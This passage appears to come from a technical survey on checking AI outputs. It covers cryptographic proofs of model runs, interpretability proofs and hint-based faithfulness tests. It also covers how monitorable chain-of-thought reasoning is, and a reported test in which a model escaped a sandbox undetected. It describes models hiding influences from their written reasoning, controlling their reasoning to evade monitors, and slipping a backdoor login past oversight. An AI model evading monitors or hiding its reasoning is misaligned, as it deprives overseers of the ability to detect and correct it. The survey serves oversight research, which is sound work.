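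Their own method, Token-DiFR, allows for this noise. To choose a token, the software adds seeded random numbers to the model's scores and takes the highest total. A Checker with the same weights and seed can run the finished text through its copy in one pass, which is faster than generating it again, and work out which token it would have chosen at each position. Over 98% of tokens match. Where they don't, the Checker measures how far the provider's token scored below its own choice. Rounding changes the choice only when two tokens nearly tie, so the gaps are small in honest runs and larger when the provider used a different model. With 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly separated honest runs from runs of a model whose weights had been compressed to four bits each to save memory. Subtler changes were harder to detect when the Checker and provider used different chips.

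Karvonen and colleagues set the pass mark by measuring honest runs, which does not establish soundness against every cheating provider.

A provider can also send compressed activations with its text. Two tokens' worth was enough to detect the four-bit model. But a provider could write any text, run the real model over it and send the genuine activations. These would show that the model had processed the text, but not that the model had written it.

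### Proving a run without sharing the weights

A company that keeps its weights secret can't let outsiders re-run the model, but it can use cryptography instead. It publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each answer, it sends a proof that the committed weights produce this text from the given prompt and seed. The Checker needs only the commitment and the proof to verify this.

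Most of a network's computation is adding up products, and many of these systems use a protocol called sumcheck to prove that a very long sum is correct. Suppose, for example, that the Subject model's operator claims that the values of f(x, y) = 2x + y + 3xy add up to 9 over the four combinations in which x and y are each 0 or 1.

1. The operator adds up over y only and sends what is left, g(x) = 7x + 1. The Checker confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 1 + 8 = 9, then picks a random x, say 5. The claim is now that g(5) = 36.
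2. The operator sends h(y) = f(5, y) = 16y + 10. The Checker confirms that h(0) + h(1) = 10 + 26 = 36, then picks a random y, say 3. The claim is now that h(3) = 58.
3. The Checker works out f(5, 3) itself and gets 58.

To claim a total of 10, the operator would have to send a line other than 7x + 1 in the first step. Two different lines cross at most once, and real systems draw x at random from an enormous range of values, so the operator is almost always left with another false claim, which the last step exposes. Each round halves the number of terms, so 30 rounds are enough for a billion terms. As in Freivalds' matrix check, randomness spreads an error that would otherwise stay in one place.

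These proofs work on whole numbers, while language models normally run on rounded decimals. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) therefore converts a model into a whole-number version and proves that version's output. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) collects performance figures that other developers have reported. The speeds below come from different hardware and security settings, so they are only a rough guide.

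| System | Model | Proving speed on one graphics processor | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion weights | 2.6 tokens per second | Xia and colleagues |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion weights | 44 tokens per second | Solberg |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B, 31 billion weights | 53 tokens per second | Xia and colleagues, from the vendor's blog |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion weights (16 billion used per token) | 111 tokens per second | Solberg |

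Year-old estimates of proving time are already out of date. In 2025, Karvonen and colleagues cited a calculation that proving a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights would take about 18 days. The calculation assumed a separate proof for every token, but newer systems prove a whole sequence at once.

Proving an answer still takes far longer than computing it. With Sable, proving takes 41 to 50 times as long and costs about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. The proof is 135 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. Xia and colleagues attribute the overhead of such systems partly to the need to account for every intermediate number in the run, and these numbers can take up much more space than the model itself.

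Sable's whole-number version also chooses the same top token as the original model at only 86.3% of positions on a standard text, so a provider has to serve that version to customers for the proof to mean anything. Two related models lost less than two percentage points on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic. Sable's proofs also leak information about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model. FlashProve, which Anthropic built, hides the weights, but Solberg says that each of its proofs covers one token by default and that it can't detect whether someone has cut a reply short. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduces the computation by proving only a sample of a model's layers, and reports a single run on a model with 70 billion weights.

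### What the right model can still get wrong

A model that ran exactly as claimed can still reason badly. Chong and colleagues say that their method doesn't address invented facts. In the 36 + 59 exchange, the model's explanation would still be unfaithful even with a perfect proof that the output came from that model.

The same cryptography can support a broader claim about the model, such as how often it refuses dangerous requests on a test. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a developer commits to the model's weights before an auditor chooses the test questions, then proves the committed model's score on them. Because the developer commits first, it can't tune the model to those questions or quietly substitute another model.

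They estimate that proving would take 131 seconds for a 13-billion-weight model on 512 tokens. They added up timings of separate operations on artificial data to get this figure, and did not prove a complete run of a real model. They also warn that a certificate covers one stated property and should not be read as a wider guarantee of safety. It shows how the model scored on the auditor's questions, and the model may behave differently on others.

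### A guarantee for every input

A Checker can cover all inputs by trying each one or by finding a reason it doesn't have to. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied how far understanding a network can shorten this work in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 tiny transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each has one attention layer and, based on the dimensions they give, 8,320 weights. The models' average accuracy is 99.92%.

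The model has 64^4 possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so a computer can run them all. This is a valid proof of the model's accuracy and requires no understanding of how the model works, but it is very long.

The researchers looked for shorter proofs by first working out what the models do. The attention layer attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Increasing a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so a number ten below the largest gets over 200,000 times less attention than the largest.

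They turned this account into programs that compute a guaranteed minimum accuracy from the weights. A mathematical proof shows that none of the programs overstates the accuracy of any model of this design, whatever its weights. Each program assumes the worst about everything the account leaves out, so if the account is wrong, the guarantee still holds but the guaranteed minimum is lower.

One shortcut relies on the way attention blends the tokens it reads. A mix of smaller numbers can't push the model further toward a wrong answer than the worst of them would if it filled all their places. The program therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers, and can infer the results for the rest. Another shortcut groups all the numbers well below the largest and assumes each is as harmful as the worst in the group. This weakens the proof only slightly, because those numbers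 get so little attention.

| Method | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average of 151 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers and use other shortcuts | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one averaging step | 2 million | 34.9% |

The first shortcut cuts the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Further shortcuts save much less work while lowering the guarantee much more. Some of the 102 methods guaranteed almost nothing, although the models themselves were just as accurate.

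Better understanding of the network led to shorter proofs. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was usually tighter when the explanation fit the model more closely, meaning that the model's attention came closer to the simple pattern of giving larger numbers more weight. Researchers can therefore grade an explanation by turning it into a proof and measuring how much accuracy the proof can guarantee.

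### How unexplained errors add up

The averaging step in the table deals with a problem that arises when a proof treats the parts of a network separately. Suppose two parts both add to the score of the right answer. On even inputs the first adds 10 and the second adds 0, and on odd inputs it's the other way round. The total is always 10, but a proof that treats the parts separately can guarantee only 0, because each part can fall to 0. To prove the true figure, it has to use the fact that the two parts never both add 0 on the same input.

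Something similar happens throughout a real network. In Gross and colleagues' models, the attention scores come from multiplying four grids of numbers together. One pattern in the result is about 620 times stronger than the next, so a proof can replace the whole product with that pattern and introduce little error. Simplifying each grid before multiplying would take less computation, but each simplification introduces its own small error. Nobody knows a short reason why these errors don't reinforce one another, so the proof must allow for the possibility that they do. The resulting limit on the error is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, too large for the proof to guarantee any useful level of accuracy.

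This happened with one attention layer. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation of why small errors stay small, which would make it harder to prove things about models with dozens of layers. They suggest that researchers might have to settle for estimates of typical behaviour instead of worst-case guarantees. Such estimates could miss a behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden, because it is unlikely to show up in typical cases.

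The models they studied also lack parts that ordinary language models have, and Qwen2.5-32B has nearly four million times as many weights. Other researchers have since adopted the method, including Wu and colleagues in 2024 and Jaburi and colleagues in 2025, according to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025). A more modest approach is to prove a claim only for a small region of inputs. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) start from an observation about which parts of one input a transformer attends to, and certify that it still holds when the input changes within set limits. With such a proof, a Checker could know that a finding isn't a fluke of one example, but not how the model behaves on a completely different request.

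### Impossible, or only too expensive?

A fixed network with a limit on the length of its input has finitely many possible inputs and takes a fixed number of steps on each. In principle, a Checker can try them all, as Gross and colleagues did. People sometimes cite Rice's theorem as a reason why nobody can verify an AI system, but it doesn't rule this out, because it concerns arbitrary programs, which may run forever. It states that no general procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless the property holds for all programs or for none.

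For a fixed network, then, the obstacle is cost. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible prompts of only 20 tokens, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. (An agent that could run forever and write unlimited notes to itself would be closer to the theorem's arbitrary program, but real agents have finite disks and finite time.)

The difference matters because better methods can reduce the computation a check needs, as the shortcuts above did, but can't make an impossible check possible. Some checks may always need too much computation, however. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are hidden behaviours that no one can find efficiently, even with access to all the weights.

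### More than one explanation that fits

Compact proofs begin with an account of how the network works, but there may not be a single correct account for careful testing to find. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether there is one, using networks small enough to try every possibility.

Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. Several combinations of simpler steps compute XOR, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". The researchers searched for explanations using the field's two usual approaches.

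First, they looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly when everything else is removed, and found 85. For each circuit, they listed every interpretation of its neurons as logic gates that matched the neurons' actual activity. Each circuit had about 536 such interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

The researchers then worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for groups of neurons that could be carrying out each step. They tested each match with interventions, changing the neurons and checking that the output changed just as it should under the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Interventions can rule out a wrong account, but here many incompatible accounts passed.

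Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and none of the networks had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of readings, up to about four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

The researchers accept that their results may not carry over to language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the small amount of noise they added, which leaves room for many explanations of how a network computes it. Language models do far more, and that might rule out most of the alternatives. But the researchers argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale should show why. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers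 alone.

Méloux and colleagues also discuss a less strict reply, that several accounts may serve one purpose. Physicists, for example, have two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions, and they use whichever is convenient. If a Checker wants to predict or control what a network does, any account that lets it do so may be good enough. Compact proofs fit this view well because their guarantees hold whichever account the researchers started from, and a second account is useful if it gives a shorter proof or a tighter bound.

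The reply helps less with faithfulness. Suppose a Subject model writes that it checked for "A or B, but not both", and a Checker with full access finds one account of the network that matches this claim and another that doesn't. If both accounts pass every test, the Checker can't tell whether the stated argument is faithful. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests, such as requiring an account to cover all of the network's internal states, with a justification for anything left out. They doubt that choosing the simplest account would be enough, and it is an open question whether the stricter tests would leave only one.

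## Experiments on checkers that read written reasoning

Méloux and colleagues couldn't single out one correct account of a six-neuron network even though they had every number in it. A Checker that sees only written reasoning has far less information, but experimenters can get around part of the difficulty. They add something to a question that may influence the model's answer, measure whether it did, and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. If the addition changed the answer but is never mentioned, the chain of thought leaves out a real cause.

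### Planting a hint

The usual addition is a hint at a particular answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) sets out the test for multiple-choice questions:

1. The Subject model reads a question, writes a chain of thought and picks an answer.
2. The experimenters put a hint in front of the same question, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. The model writes a new chain of thought and answers again.
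3. The experimenters keep only the questions where the second answer switched to the hinted option.
4. Another language model reads the second chain of thought and judges whether it acknowledges the hint. (A keyword search would be cheaper, but a text can repeat a hint without relying on it.)

The faithfulness score is the share of switched answers whose chain of thought acknowledges the hint. If the hint switches 40 out of 200 answers, and 12 of those 40 chains of thought mention it, the score is 12/40, or 30%. The score excludes the other 160 questions because the experimenters have no evidence that the hint affected those answers.

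In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models in this way. Companies train these models to write a long chain of thought before they answer. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) cites that work as finding that models can leave out information that influenced their answers, even when nothing rewards them for concealing it. Reasoning models do seem to be more faithful than ordinary ones. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were substantially more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts. But that comparison used only one set of questions and one type of hint, in which the user suggests an answer. Other researchers have found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary prompts with no planted hint.

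Chance complicates the scoring because a model picks its tokens partly at random, so its answer may switch for reasons unrelated to the hint. Suppose it chooses C in 10% of runs without the hint and in 40% with it. About a quarter of the C answers in the hinted runs would probably have come up anyway, and a chain of thought that ignores the hint may be accurate in those runs. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released a filtering method meant to make such estimates less sensitive to questions where noise dominates.

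Researchers also disagree about what a low score means. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. In the earlier cosine example, Claude 3.5 Haiku worked back from the user's guess to 0.8, but then multiplied the written 0.8 by 5. The hint test would count this simply as a failure because the text hid where the 0.8 had come from, even though the text was probably part of what produced the answer.

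The distinction matters less for a checker than for a theory of explanation. Someone who relies on the answer needs to know that the model worked backwards from the user's guess, and the written reasoning doesn't show this.

Another kind of experiment changes the chain of thought instead of the question. *Lie to Me* describes work on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it, then checked whether the answer changed. If the reasoning contains a wrong intermediate result and the model still gives the same final answer, it probably wasn't relying on that line. This tests whether the answer depends on the text, whereas the hint test looks for something the text leaves out, so a chain of thought can pass one test and fail the other.

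### When the model has to write

A model can use most hints without any intermediate steps. It can read "the answer is C" and choose C, so it doesn't need to write about the hint. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* argues that harder tasks do require a model to write out intermediate steps, because of how information moves through a transformer.

A model can pass information from a later layer back to an earlier one only by writing a token and reading it back, so a model with L layers that writes n tokens can do at most about n × L sequential steps. With 100 layers, the limit is about 100 steps for an immediate answer and 100,000 for an answer that follows 1,000 tokens of reasoning. For a task that needs 50,000 sequential steps, the model must write at least about 500 tokens.

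Korbak and colleagues call this the necessity to think out loud. They contrast it with a propensity to do so, a habit of writing out reasoning even when the model doesn't need to. Either could explain most of the known cases in which a checker caught an agent through a phrase such as "Let's hack", and the researchers say nobody knows how many cases are due to each. Monitoring that relies on habit is more fragile, since a small change in training, perhaps just a penalty for long reasoning, could remove the habit.

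Experiments support the idea that models have to write down computation they can't do internally. Emmons and colleagues compared simple hints with hints that require computation. The models readily followed simple hints, even wrong ones, but had to write out the computation to use the others. Dhoot reports the same pattern in eleven models. One such hint could be that the right option's position equals the remainder when 3,847 is divided by 4, which makes it the third option. A model that can't do this division internally has to do it in the text, where a checker can see it.

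This makes the poor results on hint tests less alarming. Those tests mostly measure whether models mention things they don't need to mention, and Korbak and colleagues point out that the usual faithfulness tests don't distinguish whether a model needs to write out its reasoning from whether it tends to. A model could score badly on hint tests and still be easy to monitor on a long, difficult task.

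However, the argument implies only that *some* of the reasoning behind a hard task appears in the text, and the harmful part might be easy enough to do without writing it down. An agent could write 5,000 tokens about how to restructure a database and decide in its activations, in a few steps, to leave itself a login. The argument also doesn't guarantee that people can understand the text. Korbak and colleagues expect that they usually can, since models learn to write from human language, but further training could erode this. They also leave open whether the worst harms require difficult reasoning.

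### Scoring the Checker

Because full faithfulness is hard to establish, many experimenters now measure monitorability directly. They give a Checker the Subject model's chain of thought, ask it a specific question about the Subject's behaviour, and compare its verdict with what they know happened. The test suite OpenAI built for its December 2025 study has three kinds of question, which Van Deventer and colleagues label as concerning interventions (did a change to the prompt affect the answer?), processes (how did the model reach its answer?) and properties of the outcome.

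Accuracy would be a misleading score here. If only one agent in a hundred misbehaves, a Checker that never raises an alarm is right 99% of the time. OpenAI uses a measure called g-mean², which multiplies two rates:

g-mean² = (share of real cases caught) × (share of innocent cases passed)

A Checker that always raises an alarm, or never does, scores 0. One that tosses a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and a perfect one scores 1.

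Omitted steps are hard to catch because the Checker has to notice something that isn't there. In one experiment, Checkers caught between 31% and 79% of omitted steps, depending on the prompt, with a false-alarm rate of 20% throughout. Under the formula above, the lowest and highest catch rates score about 0.25 and 0.63. A Checker that flagged 20% of all solutions at random would catch 20% of the omissions, so a 31% catch rate is only a little better than guessing.

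Even the best figure there means many false alarms. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 solutions have a missing step. The Checker finds 79 of them but also flags 180 of the 900 complete ones, so about 70% of its alarms are mistaken. That may be fine if an alarm only makes the agent try again. Korbak and colleagues likewise say that monitors in general can still be useful despite many false alarms when running the agent again takes few resources. False alarms are a much bigger problem if each one takes an hour of an engineer's time.

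Given this wide range, a Checker's report that it found no gap in the reasoning is also hard to interpret without knowing its prompt. If the Checker does find a gap, the Subject model may well have carried out the missing step correctly in its activations. The Checker can establish only that the written argument is invalid, meaning that it doesn't reach the conclusion by itself.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) suggests tracking legibility and coverage, which any such Checker depends on. Legibility is how easy the text is to follow, and coverage is how much of the reasoning needed for the answer appears in the text. A capable language model can grade both with a standard prompt, so measuring them takes little effort, and nobody has to invent situations in which the Subject model misbehaves.

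Neither grade measures faithfulness. Claude 3.5 Haiku's unfaithful account of how it added 36 and 59 would get full marks for both, since it's clear and contains every step a reader needs. Coverage is still useful as a warning. If it falls on hard problems while the answers stay correct, the model must be doing more of its reasoning outside the written text.

### Forty minutes of mathematics with no working

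The case for necessity depends on how much a model can do before it has to write, and that amount has risen sharply. The AI Security Institute measures it with maths problems that models must answer without written working, and rates each problem by how long a strong competition student would need. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes. No model the institute had tested earlier got beyond about six minutes.

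Both times estimate how difficult the problems are, not how long Astra took. Competition problems are compact and have short answers, and models have seen many similar ones in training, so the result may not carry over to 40 minutes of planning a fraud or a break-in.

Still, a Checker that receives one of these answers gets only a number, with no argument. It can test the answer's correctness if it can solve the problem itself, but it has no reasoning to test for validity or faithfulness, and it can't tell whether Astra used a general method or recalled a similar problem. A year earlier, the Checker could have expected several paragraphs of written reasoning for a problem this hard. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the institute's technical report on these tests, that many of the properties that make models monitorable are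 weakening, some faster than they had expected.

### The dispute over recurrent depth

In September 2026, before the institute published these results, Fortune (2026) covered reports that Astra used looped transformers, a form of recurrent depth. In terms of the earlier formula, a loop raises the number of sequential steps per token without adding layers. If a model with 100 layers runs 50 of them three times, each token passes through 50 + 150 = 200 layers in sequence, so the model needs to write only half as much text to do the same amount of sequential work.

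Several safety researchers told Fortune that they were alarmed, though not mainly about Astra. Their fear was that OpenAI had made the technique respectable. Other companies would copy it and add more loops, until models did all their reasoning where nobody could read it. (Researchers have already built small models that reason wholly in activations.)

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He wrote that he wanted to "prevent a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting" (quoted in TNW, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, answered that others might go further even if OpenAI didn't. He urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

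The two men agreed on more than the exchange suggests. Both had signed *Chain of Thought Monitorability* in July 2025. The paper recommended that developers consider whether to go ahead with a new architecture if people can't monitor its reasoning, and that they document the decision in the model's system card, the safety document companies publish with a release.

If Pachocki's figure is right, one version of the worry is unfounded. With a factor of two, the necessity argument still holds for long tasks, because a job that once needed 1,000 tokens of reasoning would still need about 500. The figure rests on the company's word, but a verified report of the kind Redwood Research has proposed would let outsiders rely on it.

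But depth only sets an upper limit on sequential work, and a better-trained network can get more done in the same number of layers. On the institute's scale, Astra's unwritten reasoning was more than six times that of any earlier model it had tested. Those models didn't include GPT-4, and student minutes don't convert into layers, so the two figures don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that a modest increase in depth can accompany a large loss of readable reasoning. This also weakens the critics' case, because if much of the loss comes from models getting better, an agreement to avoid recurrent depth would slow the loss but not stop it.

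### Control over the chain of thought

A model that needs to write out its reasoning might still be able to control what it writes. Researchers call this ability chain-of-thought (CoT) controllability and measure it by giving a model instructions about its reasoning text. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* describes a large test that OpenAI and several universities published in March 2026. Each of the more than 13,000 tasks pairs an ordinary problem with an instruction, such as to reason only in lowercase or to avoid a word that would naturally come up in solving the problem. The score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

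OpenAI reports very low scores, from 0.1% to 15.4%, for the current frontier models it tested. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* gives the same range for all 13 models, but The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a top score of 36.1%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The figures probably differ because OpenAI didn't count Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by then about a year old, as a current frontier model.

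Models were much better at following the same sort of instruction in their final answers, with scores between 37.8% and 69.3%. They had also understood the task. GPT-5.2, for example, was told to avoid the word "XOR", noticed in its reasoning that it had already used it, and then used it four more times. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores by at most four percentage points. OpenAI concluded that controllability was then unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring.

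The conclusion held for about six months. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out in September, and Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* gives its results for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens:

| Model | Chains of thought that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

These figures aren't directly comparable with the March ones, because control gets harder as reasoning gets longer, and OpenAI's March figure of 0.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking was for reasoning of 10,000 characters (about 2,500 tokens). The figures in the table can be compared with each other, and the increase is far too large to be noise.

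Long written reasoning still gives checkers some protection against deliberate omissions. The AI Security Institute asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning, and found that recent models did this better than earlier ones but had trouble keeping it up over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网 notes that the institute limits this finding to tests with explicit instructions and gives no figure for how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

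Following an instruction to write in capitals is also an odd proxy for hiding a plan. Van Deventer and colleagues tested whether the two abilities are correlated. They scored twelve models on eight instructions, which involved adding material (such as numbering every sentence), changing the style (such as writing in Spanish) or suppressing material (such as omitting a given word). They then calculated rank correlations, which are 1 when the models rank in the same order on two tasks and −1 when the order is reversed.

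The six adding and style tasks had an average correlation of 0.61 with each other, and the two suppression tasks had a correlation of 0.74. The average correlation between the two groups was −0.29, so models that were better at adding and restyling tended to be slightly worse at leaving things out. They also tended to be easier to monitor on OpenAI's tests. Only skill at suppression was sometimes associated with lower monitorability. Twelve models is a small sample, and correlations can't show what causes what, but the results are a good reason not to average all the instructions into a single score, and for a Checker to care most about suppression.

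Van Deventer and colleagues also suggest that the low scores of early 2026 were partly due to models' habit of starting their reasoning the same way. When they told the open-weight model Qwen3-32B to reason in capitals or in Spanish, among other instructions, it still had a 99.4% probability of starting with "Okay". Most failures began at the first word. A low score may therefore show that a model has trouble starting differently, which is less reassuring than if it were generally unable to shape its reasoning.

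### What drives the change

In November 2026, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI tried to identify what changed models' ability to reason without text and their control over their chain of thought during development.

Unwritten reasoning improved not only with the architectural changes mentioned earlier but also with lower perplexity in the base model, meaning the model as it stands before any training in reasoning. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If it assigns probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N tokens that actually come next in a passage, its perplexity is

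(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Companies try to lower perplexity with every generation of models because doing so generally improves a model's other abilities. If lower perplexity also makes models better at reasoning without writing it out, then some readable reasoning will be lost as models improve.

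Control over the chain of thought rose with reinforcement learning (training by reward for good results) and with training data written by other models. The rise with reinforcement learning is surprising because, in the March study, a small open model's scores fell by more than a factor of ten during such training. OpenAI wrote in November that reinforcement learning *can* increase control, so the effect may depend on what the training rewards or on the size of the model, though neither study settles this.

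Pachocki and colleagues expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. They call both quantities imperfect proxies. According to the Russian business magazine Инк, some of their tests found that models with more control over their reasoning were no better at avoiding detection, and the researchers stress that such control does not prove deliberate deception. A smaller model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger one that writes little, and is easier to monitor, but generating the extra text takes more computation.

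More direct measurements agree with the proxies. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the Astra system card as reporting a substantial decrease in monitorability, with scores significantly below those of GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. In November, OpenAI reported that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was even better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, takes this as a sign that such monitoring will soon be of little value where it matters most, though he grants that checkers that see both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage.

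His forecast goes further than the evidence. OpenAI says its findings on Astra come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. It also found no sign of steganography, or reasoning hidden in text that appears to be about something else. If that holds, the risk lies mainly in tasks that need little reasoning, and the necessity argument still applies to hard ones. But monitoring can't rely on a model behaving well on average, and a developer's failure to find hidden messages doesn't prove there are none.

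Checkers that watch only actions aren't an obvious replacement for those that read reasoning. The AI Security Institute tested models in simulated sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering the monitor in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The institute was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that used the most complicated actions.

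### Training for readable reasoning

The decline may be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its own output. Their measure is mutual information, the amount by which reading the chain of thought C reduces uncertainty about the output Y, given the prompt X:

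I(C; Y | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, C)

H stands for uncertainty in bits. Suppose that, given only the prompt, an agent is equally likely to refuse a request or comply, which is one bit of uncertainty. If the chain of thought shifts the odds to 90 to 10, about 0.47 bits remain, so the text provides about 0.53 bits of information. A chain of thought that doesn't change the odds provides no information, regardless of its length.

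Bakker and Anwar tried this extra training on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable. One had learned to compress its reasoning, one had been trained against a monitor, and one had been trained on synthetic documents. The extra training made all three more monitorable. In models whose reasoning had not been degraded, it made unsafe responses easier for checkers to predict and made the final answer depend more on the written reasoning.

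Korbak and colleagues warn that shaping the chain of thought directly can make it less faithful, and OpenAI has committed not to apply such pressure to its frontier models. Bakker and Anwar reply that their reward uses no monitor or labels, so the model doesn't learn what a Checker is looking for. That removes the most obvious danger, but text can predict an output without describing how the model arrived at it. The result that the answers came to depend more on the text therefore matters more for faithfulness. It would be worth repeating on a model as capable as Astra, which can do much more without writing out its reasoning.

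## Experiments on errors that two models share

Readable reasoning helps only if the Checker can recognise its errors. A Checker that would have made the same mistake may well accept the faulty step. If a Subject model gets 10 of 100 tasks wrong, a Checker that misses a fifth of those errors lets 2 through. A Checker that shares the Subject's weaknesses might miss three fifths and let 6 through.

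The important measure is how often the Checker misses an error when there is one, and its overall accuracy can hide this. A Checker that misses 2 errors and wrongly rejects 4 good answers gives 94 correct verdicts out of 100, the same as one that misses 6 errors and accepts every good answer.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) emphasises that the chance of a miss also varies from one error to the next. Suppose a Checker misses 20% of errors on average. If every error has a 20% chance of slipping past each check, three checks in a row let through 0.8%. But if the Checker always misses the same fifth of the errors and always catches the rest, three checks let through 20%, the same as one check. The paper concludes that anyone measuring the miss rate should use the Subject model's own mistakes, because a Checker that is excellent at catching random errors can still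 be poor at catching the ones this Subject tends to make.

### Checking one's own mistakes

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurement. Six small open-weight models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged its own answers in a new conversation. On average they accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones.

Each model also judged wrong answers from the other five, without knowing which model had written them. All six were more likely to accept their own errors than the others' errors, even after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each Checker was and for errors that any model would find hard to detect. The odds of accepting an error were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when it was the model's own. At those ratios, a Checker that accepts half of the other models' wrong answers would accept between 70% and 90% of its own.

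Hiding the proposed answer and asking the model to solve the problem again didn't help much. In 79.0% of cases, the model made the same error or a compatible one. A narrower check worked better. The model solves the problem again and turns the difference between its two answers into one specific thing to look for. A fresh copy of the model then looks for it without seeing either answer. This check accepted wrong answers at a rate 14.6 percentage points lower than the best alternative that hid the answer.

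The 71% figure is probably a poor guide to other tasks. In the same researchers' comparison, models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical images than on general ones.

Such results may owe more to uncertainty than to self-preference, a model's bias in favour of its own output. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested how much of the measured bias depends on the answer being the model's own. In the usual experiment, a model chooses between its own answer and a better one from another model. They replaced the model's own answer with a third model's inferior answer to the same question. On average, this control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and only about half of the earlier findings stayed statistically significant. Most of the apparent bias came from uncertainty, because a model that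 can't answer a question often can't judge answers to it either.

On one set of open-ended requests, the Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion weights still showed about 12 percentage points of self-preference after the correction, while the smallest Qwen2.5 models showed none.

Jin and colleagues' odds ratios compare a model's own errors with other models' errors, so uncertainty alone doesn't explain them. But the models may not have recognised their own work. A model may accept an answer for the same reasons it produced it, which would fit the 79% that repeated the error without seeing it. In that case, a Checker with different weaknesses should help, provided it can judge the question.

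### Measuring how alike two models are

A model from another company is the obvious candidate, but a different name on the model doesn't guarantee different mistakes. Counting how often two models agree won't settle the matter, because accurate models agree mostly by both being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure that removes this expected agreement. For multiple-choice questions it is

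κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

The observed agreement, c_obs, is how often the two models would pick the same option if each picked at random using the probabilities it assigns. The expected agreement, c_exp, is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach:

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

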